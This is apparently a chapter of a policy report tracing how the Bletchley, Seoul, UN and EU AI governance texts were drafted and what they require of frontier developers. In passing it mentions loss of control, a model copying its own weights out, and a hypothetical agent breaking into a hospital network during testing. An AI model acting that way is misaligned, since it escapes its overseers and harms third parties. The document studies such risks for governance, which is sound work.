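The declaration says little about loss of control, the danger that people become unable to correct or stop an AI system. It says that substantial risks may arise from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do. "Issues of control" could mean anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to an agent that resists shutdown, and the declaration does not distinguish between them. It also does not set out how to test for the problem or what a government should do if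 a developer finds it.

Governments agreed to identify shared risks, build scientific understanding of them, and develop national policies that could differ with each country's circumstances. The summit also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. The declaration gives developers of frontier models a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encourages them to be open about their plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities. These points later became more precise in Seoul.

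China's reasons for signing have to be inferred from its public positions. Two weeks before the summit, it launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to remain under human control and opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. At Bletchley, its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, argued that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. The declaration was compatible with these aims because it warned about problems controlling AI, supported help for developing countries and did not restrict any state. Signing also gave China a place in a process that might otherwise have gone ahead without it.

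*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) records that China did not sign the Seoul Declaration six months later. That declaration was also non-binding, so the lack of binding obligations can't be the whole explanation for China's signature at Bletchley. The Seoul text refers to protecting democratic values, which may have made it harder for Beijing to accept. A smaller group had also started to form at Bletchley. On the second day, several governments and leading companies, but not China, backed plans for governments to help test models before and after release. The British hosts issued this agreement as a chair's statement.

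### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its main achievement was the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which has eight clauses. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed up at first, and others later brought the total to 20. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the following summit, which France held in February 2025.

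1. Companies will assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider the results of outside evaluations where appropriate.
2. They will set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and monitor how close a model is to them. They should explain how they chose the thresholds and take advice from trusted bodies, including their home governments where appropriate.
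3. They will explain how they intend to keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or securing its weights.
4. They will set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. If they cannot keep the risks below it, they will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. They will keep investing in their ability to do all of this.
6. They will give staff clear responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the commitments.
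7. They will be publicly transparent about their progress, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should share more detail privately with trusted bodies such as their home governments.
8. They will explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess the risks, the framework and the company's compliance with it.

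The second and fourth clauses contain the most important promise. For example, a company might decide that it would be intolerable for a model to help a novice make a dangerous virus. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company might train it to refuse such requests. If people can still get around the refusals, and no other safeguard works, the company has promised to stop developing or releasing the model. The promise could therefore apply to a model that the public never sees. Neither the Hiroshima code nor the Bletchley Declaration contains anything comparable. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Bengio particularly welcomed the promise.

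The weakness in that example is that the company makes every decision. It chooses the threshold, designs the test and judges whether its safeguards are good enough, and it can rewrite its framework later. The commitments also let a company define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of the risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people will use the model. Developers often use capability thresholds because they can measure what a model can do, whereas the risk of an event that has never happened is difficult to estimate. But a capability threshold is only a rough guide to risk, because the same ability can be much more dangerous in a model whose weights anyone can download.

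Governments committed to less than the companies, which had to publish their frameworks by a particular summit. In a separate ministerial statement, 27 nations agreed only to develop proposals for shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Such thresholds would have given companies a common standard to meet. Leaders also said they intended to cooperate on the science of AI safety, which led to a network of national safety institutes.

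### Did the companies keep their promises?

By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 companies had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Some may have published one since. The 12 that had complied included the best-known American developers, so compliance covered more of the frontier than that count suggests.

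A published framework may still commit a company to very little. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and organise responsibility for them. All 12 scored low. Their wording was often too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do in a given situation or to check afterwards whether it had kept its word. This seriously weakens the promise to hold back a dangerous model, because a company can argue that its model has not reached a vaguely defined threshold.

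The study sets a demanding standard. Its criteria draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field with far less experience. They work for SaferAI, which helped shape the OECD's questionnaire and favours stricter risk management. Other reviewers might weight the criteria differently, but the vague passages would still be a problem.

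*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their frameworks, and recommends that companies hire independent reviewers to check. By May 2025 Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to do so, though the Seoul commitments do not require it.

The White House commitments of 2023 are a useful comparison because many of their 16 signatories also signed at Seoul. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on these commitments. The six highest scorers all reached at least 66%, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such promises. The first companies to sign generally did better than those that joined later, even though both groups had more than 15 months to act. This suggests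 that the commitments mostly attracted companies whose practices already fitted them, and changed the others less.

### Which of the ten proposals the texts contain

The table covers the Hiroshima code, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul company commitments. It lists the voluntary Hiroshima code's recommendations for developers as commitments.

| Proposal | Hiroshima code | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul commitments |
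|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Taken up | Weakened | Taken up |
| Capability thresholds | Left out | Left out | Taken up, though companies set the thresholds and may base them on other factors |
| Published safety frameworks | Weakened | Weakened | Taken up |
| Independent assessment | Taken up | Weakened | Weakened |
| Incident reporting | Weakened | Left out | Left out |
| Red lines | Weakened | Left out | Left out |
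| Licensing | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Limits on computing power or pace | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| International agency | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Capacity-building | Left out | Weakened | Left out |

Although the Seoul commitments advanced on the Hiroshima code in other respects, they were weaker on outside testing and left out incident reporting. The Hiroshima code explicitly calls for independent outside testing, while the Seoul commitments ask companies to consider outside results "as appropriate" and to explain whether outsiders have any role. The Seoul companies promised to work towards sharing information and to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses to them, but they did not promise to tell a government when one of their models caused serious harm.

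### Why companies made the promises

Promises by companies suited almost everyone involved. *From Turing to Tomorrow* explains that the Seoul commitments drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had, so these companies were promising to continue what they had chosen to do. Governments could announce a result without passing a law or reconciling their legal systems. A treaty would have taken years, as the Council of Europe's did, and would have required governments to restrain companies that many of them saw as important to their economies and security.

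A company can also sign when its government will not. Zhipu accepted the commitments at the Seoul summit, but China did not join the Seoul Declaration, so for a time the companies' commitments had wider international reach than the governments' declaration. No public record shows that governments at Seoul considered and rejected binding duties, so this explanation is based on the participants' incentives rather than on what they said in the talks.

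Legislators later made some use of the companies' promises. Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly build safety frameworks into their reporting requirements. This was easier because companies had already written frameworks that lawmakers could use as examples, and developers had already accepted in principle that a model might be too dangerous to release.

But governments gave up the chance to decide how much danger was acceptable. Companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty beyond criticism, and the deadline did not apply to developers that had never signed. Even full compliance would not have produced a common level of safety, because two companies could find the same dangerous ability in their models and one could release its model while the other held back, without either breaking its promise.

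## How the United Nations negotiated its AI panel and dialogue, 2023 to early 2026

The texts agreed at Hiroshima, Bletchley and Seoul each involved about 30 governments at most. In the same period, work on AI began at the UN, where all 193 member states have a say. The UN proposals appeared first in an expert report, then in the Global Digital Compact and then in General Assembly resolution 79/325. All three texts include a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. Most of the other proposals were scaled back or dropped, and governments argued for months over who would control the panel.

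### The Advisory Body's seven recommendations

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 for one year. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. They were selected from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. An interim report in December 2023 set out five principles, including that AI governance should serve the public interest, and described the functions that international institutions might need to perform.

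The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI then consulted widely. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), lists more than 250 written submissions, 18 expert sessions with over 500 participants, and more than 40 meetings with governments, UN agencies and other groups. About 350 experts answered a survey on risks and about 120 answered one on opportunities. The report describes itself as a "majority consensus" that no member had to endorse in full, so some of the 39 members may have opposed some recommendations.

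Much of the report concerns who takes part in governing AI. It compared seven initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Seven rich countries had joined all of them, and the 118 countries that had joined none included 48 of the 54 African states. The report made seven recommendations:

1. A scientific panel would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, risks and opportunities, quarterly digests on its uses for development, and extra reports when new risks emerged.
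2. A policy dialogue would meet twice a year. Governments and others would compare their approaches and voluntarily share serious incidents that had overstretched a state's agencies.
3. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and of standards for evaluating AI systems, and identify gaps.
4. A capacity development network would link training centres and give researchers access to computing power and data.
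5. A global fund would pay for similar help in countries that could not afford it. None of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country at the time.
6. A data framework would set common standards for the origin and use of training data.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six.

None of these would have imposed a duty on frontier model developers. The dialogue would have come closest to incident reporting, but only for incidents that participants chose to disclose.

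### Why the experts did not propose an agency

The Advisory Body considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage. Its members had heard from people who expected boundless benefits and others who feared extinction, and they wrote that they did not know which future was more likely. They also cited the "practical challenges to international institution-building on a larger scale". They preferred a network of small bodies that could draw on existing UN staff.

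They wrote that AI might later need an institution with more authority, including powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more acute. They pointed out that international limits on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had followed the development of ever more powerful weapons.

This argument is partly about what governments would accept, so it doesn't show that an agency was unnecessary. It is also weak on timing, because an agency takes years to negotiate and governments that wait until a danger is obvious may start too late. But an agency designed in 2024 might have had the wrong powers for the models of 2026.

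### What the Global Digital Compact kept

Governments adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its final report. They had been negotiating since April, so the final report can't have been the source of the early drafts. The zero draft that the United Nations issued on 1 April already included a panel, a dialogue, a fund and a coordinating office. The Compact and the report developed side by side, although the United Nations Information Center calls the panel the direct product of the Advisory Body's recommendation.

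The provisions for the panel became much less detailed during the negotiations. Under the zero draft, it would report every six months and, "as necessary, provide early warning". The 15 May draft dropped both the timetable and the warnings. The 26 June draft specified annual reports, but the third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dated 11 July, removed the timetable again. The adopted Compact provides for assessments of impacts, risks and opportunities but does not set their frequency.

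Drafters changed their minds several times about who should attend the dialogue. At first it would bring together experts from companies, universities, civil society and government AI safety institutes. In May it became an "International Contact Group" of government officials responsible for AI safety and governance, and in June a meeting of member states that would take account of outside views. By July it again involved "governments and all relevant stakeholders", and this version was kept.

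The dialogue's subject matter narrowed more than its attendance. In the first two drafts, its tasks included building shared understandings of risk management and safety frameworks, and in the zero draft they also included promoting safety standards developed through the AI summits. The July draft contains neither task. In a separate paragraph, the June draft had committed governments to supporting "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management". Two weeks later, this had become a commitment to share best practices and promote common understanding. These were probably the most important losses in the Compact for frontier models.

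Successive drafts weakened the commitment to a fund. The first two set a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025. The June draft kept the fund but dropped the sum, and the July draft only invited the Secretary-General to develop financing options. The adopted paragraph, published in the United Nations' *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, is slightly stronger. It "requests" these options and tells the Secretary-General to take the Advisory Body's proposal for a fund into account, but specifies that the options must be voluntary. Guterres later produced a report outlining such options, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*.

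Three other recommendations survived in reduced form. The Compact calls on existing standards organisations to work together. It assigns data governance to a working group of a UN commission, whose remit covers data in general. Camelli and de Mooij note that the recommended office became one for all digital technology and opened on 1 January 2025, succeeding the Secretary-General's technology envoy.

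The zero draft recognised the UN's "central" role in AI governance. That word later became "vital", then "critical" and finally "important", which suggests that governments wanted a smaller role for the UN. But the last version also added "shaping" governance to the list of things the UN would do.

The drafts do not show who asked for these changes. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* reports that more than ten states broke the silence procedure and that governments clashed over cross-border data flows and the military use of technology, but it does not explain why the fund was dropped. Governments may have been reluctant to pay, although contributions would have been voluntary, so they could have declined without deleting the fund. Some may have worried that an official target would create pressure to contribute.

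### The struggle over selecting the panel

The Compact left the terms of the panel and the dialogue to a second negotiation, which Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain led from January 2025. They held twelve meetings with governments by mid-June, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Other groups had one consultation, three weeks to send written submissions, and an information session. Civil society groups followed up with a joint letter, ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025). CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, asked for terms giving both bodies as much flexibility as possible.

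The method of choosing experts changed with almost every draft. In February 2025, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* suggested open nominations under a selection committee. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, the zero draft of 19 March proposed that the Secretary-General appoint 20 experts to run the work and the General Assembly elect 40 advisers to contribute to it.

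The next draft, on 15 May, replaced the tiers with a single panel of 40 members. An appointment committee would choose them, and governments would elect ten of the committee's members while the Secretary-General appointed another ten, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The draft also created a "Plenary on AI", an arm of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input. The second revision, three weeks later, dropped both the committee and the Plenary. Instead, the Secretary-General would recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint.

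Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks, gives the fullest public explanation in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel to guide its administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. His account fits the rise and fall of the Plenary, although he was on one side of the dispute. In their covering letter, United Nations (2025), the facilitators explain only that the second revision combined governments' edits with "bridging proposals" on points of disagreement.

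The argument continued to the end. The fourth revision, dated 17 July, dropped the reference to nominations by governments that the previous two had included. It allowed no more than two members from the same organisation but set no limit by nationality. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put this draft under a silence procedure, which meant it would be agreed unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. The UN General Assembly adopted a different text on 26 August, so at least one government had probably objected. The final version gives "due consideration to nominations from Member States" and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation.

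Governments agreed more easily on protecting the panel from company influence. The UN General Assembly draft of 4 June only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but the next draft required them to. Appointed members must keep their disclosures up to date, and UN employees cannot serve on the panel.

Both camps presented the result as acceptable. The Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, told the Assembly that it had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its priorities, especially capacity-building. The EU welcomed the consensus and stressed the panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Some civil society groups were less satisfied. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), written after the second revision,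 says the first revision made important improvements but reports serious concerns about whether the new bodies would promote human rights and transparency.

### "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive"

The May draft asked for an annual "policy-relevant" summary. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that the 4 June draft also required the summary to be non-prescriptive. That wording remained in every later text and now governs the panel's reports.

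The resolution does not define the term. On an ordinary reading, the panel may describe the likely effects of a policy but may not tell governments to adopt it. Suppose research shows that outside testers find dangerous model abilities that developers miss. The panel could report this and compare countries that require outside testing with those that do not, but it could not recommend that governments require it.

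The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the Advisory Body cited as a precedent, works under a similar rule. But governments have much more control over the IPCC's reports because, as Oweke explains, they help to set its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. Resolution 79/325 includes no such approval step for the AI panel. The panel's chairs hear governments' views in the General Assembly up to twice a year, and the panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue. Governments therefore limited the kind of conclusion the scientists could reach without gaining a right to edit the text. This arrangement is also faster, since the AI panel must report every year, while an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years.

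Diplomats and experts who met in New York in February 2026 generally accepted the restriction. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) reports that they saw the panel's value in clarifying risks and trade-offs rather than prescribing policy.

The panel's assessments must draw on existing research, a less noticed restriction that may matter more for frontier models. The elements paper of February 2025 had proposed that the panel issue early warnings and do some targeted research of its own, but the resolution includes neither. Developers hold much of the evidence about their most capable models and choose what to publish, and the resolution gives the panel no power to request the rest. The panel can, however, issue thematic briefs whenever it considers them necessary, so it could draw attention to a new danger between annual reports.

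### Military AI, money and the next agreement

The exclusion of military AI became firmer as the talks went on. The Advisory Body had suggested that the UN's AI office focus on civilian uses, and the Compact applies only to the non-military domain. The resolution's second revision only recalled that limit. The third stated it outright, a change that Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* highlighted. The UN General Assembly draft of 17 July extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue.

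This boundary is awkward for general-purpose models, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or an army exploit them. The panel can assess that ability, but not its military use.

The zero draft of the resolution asked the Secretary-General to set up a secretariat drawing on the new digital office, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's telecoms agency). The final text asks for support from across the UN "within existing resources and mandates". Oweke attributes this partly to rivalry between UN agencies, which compete for mandates and a shrinking pool of donations. He writes that governments did not want to give the digital office the job and wanted UN staff to stick to administration and logistics.

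From the third revision on, the drafts required that voluntary contributions from states, companies and other donors be made public. Disclosure makes influence easier to detect, but the panel could still depend on money from companies whose products it assesses.

The May draft of the UN General Assembly text provided for a declaration on AI governance, which the draft of 24 June replaced with a further resolution. The July draft returned to a declaration, which companies and other groups could also endorse. The adopted text provided only for consultations.

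### What became of the seven recommendations

| Recommendation | Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Resolution 79/325, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Taken up, with no timetable | Taken up, with one non-prescriptive report a year |
| Twice-yearly policy dialogue | Taken up, with no timetable | Taken up, but once a year and without incident-sharing |
| Standards exchange | Weakened to a call for standards bodies to cooperate | Left out |
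| Capacity development network | Weakened to partnerships and existing schemes | Weakened to a topic for the Dialogue and encouragement to UN agencies |
| Global fund | Weakened to a request for voluntary financing options | Left out |
| Data framework | Weakened to a working group on data in general | Left out |
| AI office | Weakened to an office for all digital technology | Left out; existing UN bodies provide support |

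The resolution's purpose was to set up the panel and the Dialogue, which was narrower than the Compact's purpose, so not every omission in its column is a rejection.

Of the ten proposals for frontier models, only capacity-building has a substantial place in either text. The Compact commits governments to it in general terms, and the resolution encourages UN agencies to provide it. Neither text requires testing before release, capability thresholds, published safety frameworks, independent assessment of models or incident reporting, and neither includes red lines, licensing, limits on computing power or an international agency. The panel reviews published research and does not examine particular models, so its work isn't independent assessment in the sense used here.

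### Choosing the members, and the American objection

The Secretary-General's call for candidates closed on 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people had applied or been nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. On 4 February 2026, Guterres proposed 40 experts, including two each from the United States and Germany, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The 40 came from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations.

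The United States then asked for a recorded vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. Newsday reported that America's European allies voted in favour.

The American representative based her objection on sovereignty. She called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

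The charge of regulation is weak, since neither body can bind anyone and the panel may not recommend policy. The complaint about the UN's competence is harder to dismiss, because it concerns how far the UN's work should extend rather than what these bodies can do. But the United States, also under President Trump, had let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote six months earlier. It could have demanded a vote and opposed the resolution, as it did that same day with an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, which no other country opposed. The United States did not explain in its February statement why it had waited to object.

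Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said this person had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, which raised a possible conflict of interest. Paraguay and Tunisia gave no reasons in the UN's account of the meeting. Mexico regretted that a vote had taken place, as did the Group of 77 and China. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

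### Does political selection harm the science?

Ukraine's complaint illustrates the main argument against letting governments help select the panel. If states nominate experts and then vote on them, they may choose members partly for political loyalty, and readers may discount the panel's findings even when the science is sound. Britain told the Assembly that the panel's legitimacy depended on trust in its independence and rigour. It urged the members to agree on how to write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish the rules. The resolution had left these questions open. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text.

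The reply is that governments tend to ignore panels they had no part in creating. Oweke argues that governments accept findings from institutions they see as representative and responsive to their priorities, while a panel completely isolated from them may be irrelevant to policy. Geography is another reason to involve governments. Only about 2% of AI research originates in Africa, according to the UN Foundation, so a panel chosen on publications alone would probably include very few Africans. Nearly half of the members eventually appointed come from developing regions.

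The IPCC's experience only partly supports the reply. Governments' involvement has helped give its findings political weight, but Oweke acknowledges that approving its reports has become harder as climate policy has grown more divisive. The American vote also shows that taking part in a panel's creation does not guarantee support for it. But the United States has its own developers and testing institute. A country with neither has more reason to use a shared assessment and to care whether it had a say in who wrote it.

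The appointment procedure gives the scientists some protection. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so no government could remove a researcher it disliked. But this also meant Ukraine could not challenge one member without withholding its support from the other 39.

Technology companies could also put pressure on the panel. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and Oweke doubts that disclosure rules alone can keep the panel free of the industry's influence. Governments will have another opportunity to influence the panel during the Compact's review in 2027–28, when the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Oweke told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that he sees the review as a chance to strengthen both bodies. But it also means that the panel will send its first reports to governments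 that can end its mandate.

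## Drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models on 10 July 2025. The code sets detailed safety rules for the companies that build frontier models, and the EU wrote it while UN delegates were negotiating a panel that may not prescribe policy. The drafting is easier to follow than any other process covered here because the European Commission, the EU's executive, released three complete drafts before the final text, and the drafters explained many of their changes in the second. Over the four versions, the rules on reporting incidents became stricter, the promise to inform the public became weaker, and the rule on outside testing loosened and then tightened again.

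### Article 56 and the value of a signature

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, came into force on 1 August 2024. Legislators added its rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations and left them relatively underspecified, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). All providers of such models must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law, with some exceptions for open-source models. Article 55 adds four duties for the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must:

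- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the authorities;
- keep the model and its hardware secure.

The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties. A company might think a week of automated tests is enough, while a regulator might expect months of work by specialists. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that Article 56 is meant to fill this gap with a code that turns the duties into working rules. The article makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for organising the work, and requires the drafters to take account of international approaches. The drafters named the G7 code, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul commitments among their sources.

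Signing is optional, but ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the code the default way to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) calls "comply or explain". For instance, it might have to defend its whole method of testing for biological risks, while a signatory could point to the relevant measure in the code. Under the Act, the Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

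Signing the code does not guarantee safety from prosecution. Every version says that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Formal European technical standards are also supposed to replace the code.

### Chairs, working groups and workshops

The AI Office appointed 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs to draft the code. It chose them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests in the outcome. They ran four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should organise themselves to manage it. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical measures.

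Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. They included developers, businesses that build on other companies' models, copyright holders, civil society groups and academics, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. EU governments followed the work through their representatives on the AI Board, and public bodies from other parts of the world attended as observers.

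Participants could speak in working-group meetings or comment in writing. The European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) asked them to rate the text from 1 to 5 and limited comments on the draft as a whole to 2,000 characters, roughly 300 words, with further space for individual sections. The opening consultation received 427 submissions, the survey on the first draft 354 and the survey on the second 336. Interest held up, though these counts don't measure how much any submission influenced the code.

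The chairs also met developers in separate workshops, the first on 23 October 2024, three weeks before anyone else saw a draft. The Commission justified these meetings by calling developers the code's "main addressees". In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced that the chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society groups and for businesses that use the models, but the last round of drafting had already begun.

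The timetable was tight. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the second appeared three weeks after that deadline. The chairs warned that they had not had time to consider everything, so unchanged clauses in the second draft had not necessarily been debated. The Act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, and the chairs missed that date by ten weeks.

### From six systemic risks to four

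The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 14 November, listed six risks that companies should treat as systemic. These were help with cyberattacks; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; "loss of control"; "large-scale discrimination"; and the "automated use of models for AI Research and Development". The drafters feared that the last of these could speed up AI development unpredictably.

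The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 19 December, left five risks on the list. The chairs had made automated research part of a broader risk called "loss of human oversight". The final version of the safety rules, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), lists four risks because it drops discrimination. It also restores the name "loss of control" and defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition is far more precise than the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "issues of control".

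Both risks missing from the list still appear elsewhere in the code. A company must look for further systemic risks, and in doing so must consider discrimination, privacy, the environment and several other subjects. It may conclude that none of these is systemic for its model, but it must always analyse the four listed risks. The code still includes automated research as a possible source of risk. Companies must also tell the AI Office how they expect to develop a model over the next six months, including through the use of other AI models.

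The chairs gave no specific reason for either removal. ACM Europe TPC, the policy committee of a society of computing professionals, had asked them to take automated research off the list, but they may have had other reasons for doing so. A plausible legal explanation for removing discrimination is that the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. But the same argument would have applied to the first draft, which included discrimination.

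### Incident reports with deadlines

The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the first two drafts did not turn this into a number of days. The final code does. The time allowed depends on the harm and runs from the moment a company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
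| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to start the process. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep its records for at least five years, up from 12 months in the second draft.

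The category of cybersecurity breaches is especially relevant to agents. If a company's agent broke into a hospital's network during a test, the company would have five days to report the breach, whether or not it knew of any harm to patients. It would report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities in the EU. The code does not provide for notifying countries outside the EU.

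The rules on near misses, by contrast, became weaker. The first draft required companies to report "serious incidents and near-misses". The second only encouraged them to report near misses, a change the chairs described as resolving an inconsistency in the earlier text. In the final code, a near miss does not trigger an incident report. It can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model, so the AI Office may still learn of it, but later and less directly. This is a loss, because regulators in fields such as aviation learn a great deal from near misses.

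### Numerical targets that lasted one draft

The first draft contained few details and many open questions. In the second, the chairs added "key performance indicators", numerical targets a company could use to show that it was keeping its promises. For example, at least 80% of the tests for the most serious risks would have to be state of the art. When testing for these risks, a company would also have to spend 75% as many engineering hours on drawing out a model's full abilities as it spent on its largest project unrelated to safety.

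These indicators were explicitly preliminary, and industry disliked them. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argued that a fixed share of engineering hours would lock in current methods and discourage companies from automating their tests. The criticism is fair, because a company that invented a faster test could miss the target while one doing slow, wasteful work met it. But the paper's preferred alternative, rules about outcomes, is harder to enforce when nobody agrees on how to measure a safe outcome.

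The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March, dropped the targets, or key performance indicators, and "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments". It contained 16 commitments on systemic risk, which the final text reduced to ten, partly by merging them.

The final code is still detailed, but it relies mostly on standards such as "appropriate" and "state of the art". A company has to use the best available techniques to draw out a model's abilities, and must do so at least as well as a realistic attacker could. For security, the third draft named a protection level devised by RAND, an American research organisation. Under the final version, a company should instead be able to resist about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. This test is clearer than "adequate",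 although the company is the first to judge whether it has passed.

In every version of the code, companies set the levels at which a risk becomes unacceptable, as they do under the Seoul commitments. The second draft suggested that these levels should, where possible, use a scale that allowed comparison between companies. The final code asks each company to describe and justify its own levels, say what safeguards each level would require, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level it has already reached. Unlike under the Seoul commitments, a regulator can read the justification and challenge it.

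### What the public is allowed to see

Under the first draft, companies would promise to publish both their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models. They could remove passages that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. The second draft kept this as a minimum but allowed "similar documents (such as model cards or system cards)", which developers usually release with a new model, in place of the full reports. The chairs said they made the change because providers had complained that publishing the reports was "overly burdensome and goes beyond the requirements of the AI Act".

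The third draft made publication conditional, with companies publishing relevant information only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The final text has a similar condition, "if and insofar as necessary", and companies need publish only "a summarised version" of each document. They need not publish a report on a model that is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed.

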